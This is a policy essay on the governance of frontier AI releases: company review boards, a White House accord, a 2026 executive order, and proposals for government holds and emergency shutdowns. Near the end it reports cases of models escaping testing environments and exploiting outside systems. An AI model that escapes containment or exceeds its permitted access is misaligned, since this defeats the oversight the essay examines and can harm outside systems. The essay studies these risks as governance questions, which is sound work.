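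OpenAI also described a new alarm that comes close to being binding by default. When its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which does not stop automatically.

### The White House accord

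On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord on the most powerful AI models. National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
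3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator, and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The accord gives none of these layers an express power to stop a release. Managers can hold back their own model, as they could before. The internal team and the evaluator only report what they find. The board committee comes closest to having a veto, but the accord does not specify what the committee must do about a serious problem, or what happens if managers ignore the committee. OpenAI's committee can halt a release under the company's agreement with the attorneys general.

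The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not define what counts as an independent auditor, and companies do not have to publish the audits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, welcomes this flexibility because companies can choose a technically skilled auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It also notes that a new company that never signed would have no clear duty to follow the accord.

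The outside evaluator may still improve decisions. Directors who know only what managers tell them have little reason to object, and a critical outside report makes it harder for them to claim later that they did not know about the problems. The report must arrive before a release to affect it, but the accord sets no timetable.

### Whether a company board should have a veto

Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal review board's decisions legally binding, because the company controls the board and can disband it. A board set up as a separate organisation could sign a contract with the company that makes the board's decisions binding. If the company broke the contract, it might have to pay a penalty, but the board could not physically stop a release. The contract could let the company's directors override the review board, perhaps by a majority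 as large as the one that voted for the review board's decision.

They expect a board with binding powers to reduce risk more than one without them, but they expect many companies to refuse to create one. An outside board would take longer to get information and to understand how the company works. Any board might make staff less careful if they assume it will catch what they miss.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to act if it needs a very large majority or quorum. Whether that is dangerous depends on what happens when the board doesn't act. If only three of seven members attend, the company can release the model under a rule that requires four votes to stop a release, but not under one that requires four votes to approve it.

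Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, want AI companies to accept some of a review board's decisions as binding and to answer all its other recommendations in public. They would give the board money that the company could not take back. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and the company could remove them only for cause. Members would also publish their reasons and apply standards that the company could not change for convenience.

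These protections address weaknesses that have damaged other boards. But the Oversight Board's record is evidence for binding power mainly over small decisions, such as whether to restore a post. Withholding a new model could cost a company far more. Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that AI raises different technical questions, but they do not specify whether decisions about releases should be binding, so a company could adopt most of their plan and still leave releases to its executives.

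*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, by a former Google DeepMind employee, proposes a body with no veto. It would review contracts with armies, police forces and intelligence agencies, not model releases. Seven senior employees would check sensitive contracts against two rules, one requiring human control over the use of force and the other barring untargeted profiling. They would have ten business days before signature, which could be extended by ten more.

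The chief executive could ignore a finding that a contract broke the rules. If a majority of the body stood by the finding, ignoring it would count as an override, and a yearly report to all of the company's AI employees would include the number of overrides. The company would have to give those employees 30 days' notice, including a list of unresolved findings, before changing the body's mandate or structure. A supermajority of the body could also take its concerns to the board of directors, although the proposal's introduction describes this power as something to concede in negotiations.

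In the cost-of-acting model, the count raises k for an override. Suppose a chief executive receives findings against three contracts that would benefit the company by 1, 3 and 10 units. If nobody learns about overrides, the chief executive signs all three. If each override causes 2 units of trouble with staff, the chief executive drops the first contract and signs the other two. The count therefore has the least effect on the contracts that the company wants most. It would work better if employees learned, in time to object, which findings the chief executive had rejected, but military secrecy would often prevent that.

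This proposal is the easiest of the three for a company to accept, because executives would still make every decision. It would also produce the override figures that are missing for most AI companies. OpenAI's framework already lets employees request a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so adding a yearly count of how often leaders rejected them would be a small step.

### The case for leaving the decision to executives

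Executives can argue that they know the product and have to answer for it. A chief executive may lose their job if a release goes badly, whereas a reviewer who blocks a useful model for six months may face no consequences and so could be too cautious. Internal reviewers can talk to the engineers every day, while many directors work part-time and depend on managers for information.

Internal boards can also act quickly. No outside board could meet within the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for investigating an alarm. OpenAI's rule against filibusters similarly keeps an advisory group from delaying a decision by failing to reach one.

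Anthropic also argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This assumes that the careful company's models are safer than those that would replace them, which executives may believe too readily about their own models. It is therefore sensible that Anthropic requires its board and Trust to approve some decisions of this kind.

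National Law Review points to the main weakness in the executives' case, which is the enormous financial incentive to release a model quickly even when tests find unresolved risks. Much of the harm from a bad release could also fall on people who have no say over the chief executive's job. The need for speed mostly supports letting executives stop a model, since a release can usually wait a few days. A company could therefore let any senior safety officer pause a model at once but require directors to approve its release.

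### Promises that are harder to change

A company can usually rewrite its own policy. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its scaling policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the changes were small, and some added oversight (Anthropic 2026, version history). But in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped a promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever competitors did. It now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, but makes no such firm promise if competitors are close.

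OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than that competitor. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after concluding that Astra might have reached that level, the company was still promising to revise the framework.

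A review board's influence also depends on who can change the rules it applies. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on any change to the Preparedness Framework, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties in California and the European Union. The company must present major changes to that framework to the board's safety committee "for oversight", which is weaker than needing the committee's approval. Changes to Anthropic's scaling policy need the approval of its board, which must first consult the Trust.

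Publishing a promise may give it some legal force. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that broke its public commitments under the White House accord. That would discourage false promises, but a company could still openly withdraw a promise before acting against it.

A company's founding documents are harder to change than a policy. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation now includes its mission that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity. Under OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general, directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. In its September 2026 review, the campaign group Not For Private Gain still called this the most important concession. Anthropic's Trust also has a governing agreement, but Yoshino and Lemos complain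 that it is not public and that shareholders keep little-understood powers to override the Trust.

The attorneys general can also enforce their agreement with OpenAI, which a new chief executive could not cancel by publishing another framework. The safety committee must stay with the nonprofit that controls the business, and its chair cannot sit on the business's board. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, and pay for experts if the attorneys general want help assessing it. These terms appear in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

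The agreement still leaves the committee exposed to commercial pressure. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the business. The nonprofit receives extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could bias the committee towards speed, according to Not For Private Gain. Part of the committee's authority apparently rests on an unpublished document from September 2024.

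The attorneys general could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, but they would first have to find out. The agreement entitles them to meet OpenAI's senior executives at least quarterly, but it does not require OpenAI to get their approval before releasing a model.

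## Government review of AI models before release

No federal law requires an American company to get permission before releasing an AI model. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary review, and ten days later his administration used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models offline. Companies, legislators and the state of California have proposed plans that would give review a clearer legal basis. The plans differ on who should be able to stop a release and what should happen if the reviewer runs out of time.

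### Executive Order 14409

The Commerce Department already had a small body that tested models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it access to models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House began to consider a more formal review after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Anthropic gave access only to approved organisations because it thought the model was far ahead of others in cybersecurity, as Gold reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026).

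Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process with three parts:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of cyber abilities.
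2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days therefore end at the first limited release, which may come well before the public launch. The order also rules out treating this process as authority for mandatory licensing or clearance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the President could not have imposed licensing by order anyway without an existing or new statute authorizing it.

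On paper, the government only advises. The order gives nobody the power to stop the release, even if the NSA finds a serious danger on the last day. If the NSA has not finished by then, the developer can go ahead.

Officials had 60 days to work out the details. On 4 August they went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

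De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that nobody has defined when the 30-day period starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when it ends. De Mooy accepts that the test methods should stay classified. But export rules on encryption used to list the key lengths they covered, so companies could work out their duties without seeing how the government assessed a product.

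### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, probably because a company cannot easily check the nationality of every online user. The models stayed offline for 19 days. De Mooy notes that the shutdown surprised Anthropic's customers, and that the government had published neither its criteria nor a way for the company to get the models reinstated.

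Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the models broadly.

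The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review is now voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but events support its argument. Although the executive order allowed OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 without an answer from the government, OpenAI waited for approval after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so the default in practice was to hold the model back.

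Two cases are little evidence of a system. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but outsiders cannot check whether it was. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "almost vibes-based" in remarks reported by PYMNTS, and said the government had not hired the experts it needed.

The latest federal steps give the government no new power to stop a model. On 3 December, officials met the companies that signed September's White House accord and agreed with them on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

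### Who could stop a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated the same day as the executive order, proposes compulsory testing of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a deadline for each review, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty.

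CAISI's recommendations would thus be advisory, and it could delay a release only while the review lasted. But the blueprint would bar federal agencies from using a model that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that wanted government customers would have a reason to let the testers finish.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft federal law, also relies heavily on information. De Mooy describes transparency rules, independent audits and security testing, but mentions no power to hold a release and no deadline for a review. The draft would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. De Mooy considers such a figure useful only as a first screen, because a developer can stay just below it, and later training that takes little compute can make a model much more capable without taking it over the threshold.

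Anthropic goes further. Anthropic (2026) set out a range of options in June, including one in which a government agency could prohibit deployment on four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required safety reports or outside evaluation.
2. The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

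The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, and it might not be allowed to act on its own view of the risk. Under the second limit, a government scientist who found a danger that the evaluator had missed could not use the finding as grounds for a ban.

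The wording also leaves some doubt about whether a model's first release is covered, because the fourth ground refers to models "as deployed" and the ban covers "further" models. Anthropic's stated aim is to block or deter dangerous deployments, so it presumably means to include planned releases, but a legislature would need to state this in the law.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would begin with voluntary testing, whose results developers could ignore, and later require models to pass. A model would then stay off the market until it had finished and passed its tests, just as new drugs in the United States have needed approval before sale since 1962.

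California's plan concentrates on emergencies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations that the state drew up with four outside experts and published on 18 November. The state would set baseline safety standards, and developers would have to let independent organisations test their models throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could also order an immediate shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed.

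The report has no legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has also promised to move quickly on shutdown powers (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

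Congress could later override state laws. OpenAI wants it to do so for the most serious AI risks once a national framework exists. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework.

### One model under each plan

Suppose a developer submits a model for a 30-day review. The reviewer might clear it, find a serious risk on day 25, or still be testing on day 30. Of the plans described here, only the executive order specifies 30 days, but the example applies that period to all of them.

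The last row illustrates a design that nobody has actually proposed. In it, a federal board reviews the model, and if the board recommends a hold, the hold stands unless the Secretary of Commerce lifts it and publishes the reasons. The board can extend the review once, by 15 days, if it provides a written list of the tests still missing.

| Plan | Reviewer clears it | Serious risk on day 25 | Not finished by day 30 |
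|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Release | Release, unless the developer agrees to wait or officials use another law | Release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release, with the findings published | Developer decides and publishes its response | Release without penalty |
| Anthropic's option of agency review | Release | Agency may seek a ban if the developer or an outside evaluator found the risk | Agency may seek a ban if a required evaluation is missing |
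| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | Release | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | Release | No release without a pass | No release without a pass |
| California's report | Release, with continuing checks | Shutdown only if the danger is imminent and the developer cannot or will not contain it | No emergency shutdown on this ground alone |
| Illustrative board | Release | Hold, unless the secretary lifts it with published reasons | One 15-day extension, then release |

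The last column shows who bears the burden of a slow review. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the public bears the risk of an untested model, while a compulsory pass makes the developer lose sales. Anthropic's first and third grounds also put the burden on the developer, which is reasonable because the developer hires the evaluator and can give it more time. It would be harder to justify making a company wait because a government laboratory was short of computers.

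Under the illustrative board, a specific finding delays a model's release for as long as the finding stands, but a slow review delays it for only 15 days. The board can still get around the 15-day limit by recommending a hold whenever it is behind schedule. To prevent this, the law would have to require evidence of a particular danger, which the secretary and a court could check.

### When a court has not yet ruled

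Anthropic and California would both let officials act before a judge hears the case. Under Anthropic's court-based option, an emergency measure lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it, but a shutdown order under California's plan takes effect immediately and stays in force during judicial review, although the developer can ask for a temporary injunction.

Suppose officials shut down a model on 1 March and the court takes 30 days to rule. If the emergency period is 14 days, Anthropic's rule puts the model back in service on 15 March, 16 days before the ruling. California's rule keeps it out of service until the ruling on 31 March, unless the judge grants an injunction or the danger passes before then.

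California's rule seems better to me for a true emergency, because a model that may be about to cause a disaster shouldn't be restarted just because the court is busy. Its weakness is that officials with a weak case have no reason to hurry. A law could deal with this by making them file their evidence in court within, say, three days or lose the order. If they filed on time, the order would stand until the judge ruled.

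### Testing the illustrative board

A developer would lose revenue every day its model was on hold, so it would lobby hard the one official who could end the hold with a signature. The official could also face political pressure to lift it. On 29 September, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). After that promise, a secretary whom the President can dismiss would find it hard to keep a leading American model on hold for long.

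Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for leading firms to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk wanted safety measures to have time to catch up. But an executive who sincerely wants the whole industry to slow down can still press to release his own finished model, because delaying only one company's model helps its competitors.

Requiring published reasons makes it harder for the secretary to lift a hold, because everyone could read those reasons if the model later helped someone attack a hospital. This should stop a secretary who only mildly prefers release, but not one who is convinced that holds help China. Maryland's deadline similarly did not make an unwilling governor grant parole.

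The low override threshold also makes mistakes easier to correct. If an anxious board held a harmless model, the secretary could lift the hold in a day, while a lawsuit might take months. Requiring a second signature, perhaps from the NSA director, would make it harder to lift a hold on a whim, but it would protect less than it appears to because both officials answer to the same President. A short delay before the secretary's decision took effect, such as five days, might protect more because board members could respond in public and Congress could ask questions before the model came out.

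The board would also need enough staff. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that CAISI had far less staff and computing power than the companies whose models it tests. Suppose a board can finish two reviews a month and developers submit three models. If the default is release, one model in three goes out without a full review. If the default is to wait, the queue grows by one model a month. After six months, six models would be waiting, and a new one would wait three months for its review to start.

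Under either default, a government can therefore change the result by cutting the board's budget. Congress could charge developers a fee for each review so that the board's income grew with its work. However, a board funded by fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. The fee would have to be compulsory and the same whatever the board recommended.

Control over the members is a more immediate problem. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post of CAISI director after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, although Tom's Hardware notes that he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. Days after the June order, the administration reportedly also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. A secretary with similar control over the illustrative board could choose members who would not recommend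 a hold, and so would never need to lift one.

Congress could limit dismissals of board members to good cause, as it could for the Preventive Services Task Force. It could also require the board to publish each recommendation, with any secret details removed, on the day it goes to the secretary.

American appointments law limits how strong these protections can be. If nobody could review the board's holds, its members would probably need Senate confirmation. The secretary's power to lift a hold helps avoid that requirement, especially if, as in *Braidwood*, the secretary can act before the recommendation takes effect. If the board recommends a hold on day 25, the secretary has five days to act, because the developer could not have released the model before day 30 anyway.

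An order to shut down a model already in use has no such interval. Congress would be safer giving the secretary that decision from the start and having the board only advise.

The President could not create the board alone, because holding back a model against its developer's wishes requires a statute, as Just Security's argument about licensing implies. If Congress wanted the power to reverse the secretary's decisions, as the Center for American Progress suggests for restrictions on models, *Chadha* would require it to pass a new statute each time.

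### Holding by default and releasing by default

When a review is unfinished, a rule that favours release will sometimes let out a dangerous model, and a rule that favours holding will delay many harmless ones. How often each mistake happens matters less than how much damage it does and whether anyone can undo it. A developer can release a delayed model later and can switch off a released model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that the public has downloaded.

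Suppose a review needs 20 more days, each day of delay does 1 unit of harm, and finishing the review would catch 60 per cent of dangerous models. If a dangerous release does 10,000 units of harm, waiting is worthwhile when more than one model in 300 is dangerous. If it does only 500 units, that threshold rises to one in 15.

By this calculation, the best default depends on the model. A hold makes sense for a model with abilities that no earlier one had, especially if people will be able to download it, while release makes sense for a small update to a model that has already passed. OpenAI's blueprint similarly asks for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, and these would work just as well if the reviewer could block a release.

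Each default also gives someone a reason to delay. If a model can be released once the review deadline passes, a developer gains by answering questions late, and reviewers may be tempted to keep restarting the review period, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. If the model is held until the government acts, a government that dislikes a company can keep its model off the market by not reviewing it, without giving a reason.

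De Mooy argues for release on this second ground. In this proposal, review should have a maximum length, and the model should be released when the review ends. A government that wants to restrict the model for longer should have to name the law it is using and explain why. Every review would end in a written decision, which could be permission, permission with conditions, a limited release, a short delay for more evidence, or a restriction.

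People with very different politics share this concern about arbitrary power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government that can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may output. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Nobody has shown that either has happened. But roughly 100 organisations have early access under the current process, and De Mooy notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them.

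A release default alone would not prevent this kind of abuse. The executive order already favoured release when the administration shut down Anthropic's models under a different law. Rules requiring reasons, equal treatment and access to a court have to cover every power that officials can use against a model, or officials will choose the power with the fewest conditions.

Delay also keeps useful products from people who need them. A model that can break into a hospital's computers can help the hospital find the weaknesses before attackers do, so withholding it from everyone may leave defenders worse off. The executive order provides for limited release to trusted partners, which reduces this loss. But the choice of partners matters, because a small clinic left off the list faces the same attackers as a large hospital that gets access.

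RANE, a risk intelligence company, argues that the restrictions of June 2026 slow American innovation and could let China win in developing and selling competing models. This objection is stronger the longer a hold lasts and the closer the rivals are. The Center for American Progress describes the leading American developers as clearly ahead, and a lead small enough to be erased in 12 or 19 days would matter little. The objection would be stronger against repeated holds of three months.

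The risk to foreign sales seems more serious to me, because it does not depend on the length of the hold. A German bank that learns it can lose its AI supplier overnight has a reason to choose one that Washington cannot cut off. Published rules and some advance notice would ease that fear, while a purely discretionary system makes it worse even if officials seldom use it.

The case for a holding default is that the developer knows its model best, chooses when to submit it and earns money from a quick release. Under a release default, the reviewer has to find a problem before the deadline. The developer has a strong reason to hand over its evidence early under a holding default, because it has to satisfy the reviewer before it can release the model.

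The public may see the harm from a hold on an AI model more clearly than the harm from a slow drug approval, since businesses noticed at once when Anthropic's models went offline. Developers can also publicise a hold to millions of users. Regulators who review AI models may therefore be less tempted than drug regulators to delay too much, and more tempted to let models through.

### Models already at work inside the company

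None of these release rules covers the period when only the developer is using the model. The executive order counts its 30 days back from the first release to outside partners. By then, the developer's staff may have used the model for months to write code, run experiments or help design its successor.

Some of the worst recent incidents happened during testing. According to the Governor of California, the state's recommendations followed dozens of cases in which models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. A board that could only hold a release would not have prevented these escapes.

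A hold on release could increase the danger inside the company. A developer that cannot sell a model can still run it, and may use more of its computers for its own research. Competitors and the public would see less of the model's effects while the company grew more dependent on it.

OpenAI's blueprint would have outside organisations certified by CAISI periodically inspect highly capable models in internal use, security, and progress towards AI that improves itself. Anthropic would require developers to cover internal models in their six-monthly risk reports if those models were substantially riskier than the ones they sell. Both plans would produce information, but a report every six months could arrive long after a fast-moving project had become dangerous.

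California would go furthest. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they spend on automating AI research, and the state could cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Developers would also have to report critical incidents to the authorities within 48 hours, compared with 15 days under current law. A cap would be hard to enforce because ordinary coding help and automated research use the same models and computers, and inspectors would need detailed access to tell them apart.

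Reviewing every internal model for 30 days would be impractical because researchers try many versions they never intend to sell, and most are no more dangerous than the version before. A government could instead require a developer to notify the board when an internal model first crosses a set capability threshold, and let work continue unless the board found a specific danger. The board's power to recommend a hold would then cover internal use as well as release.
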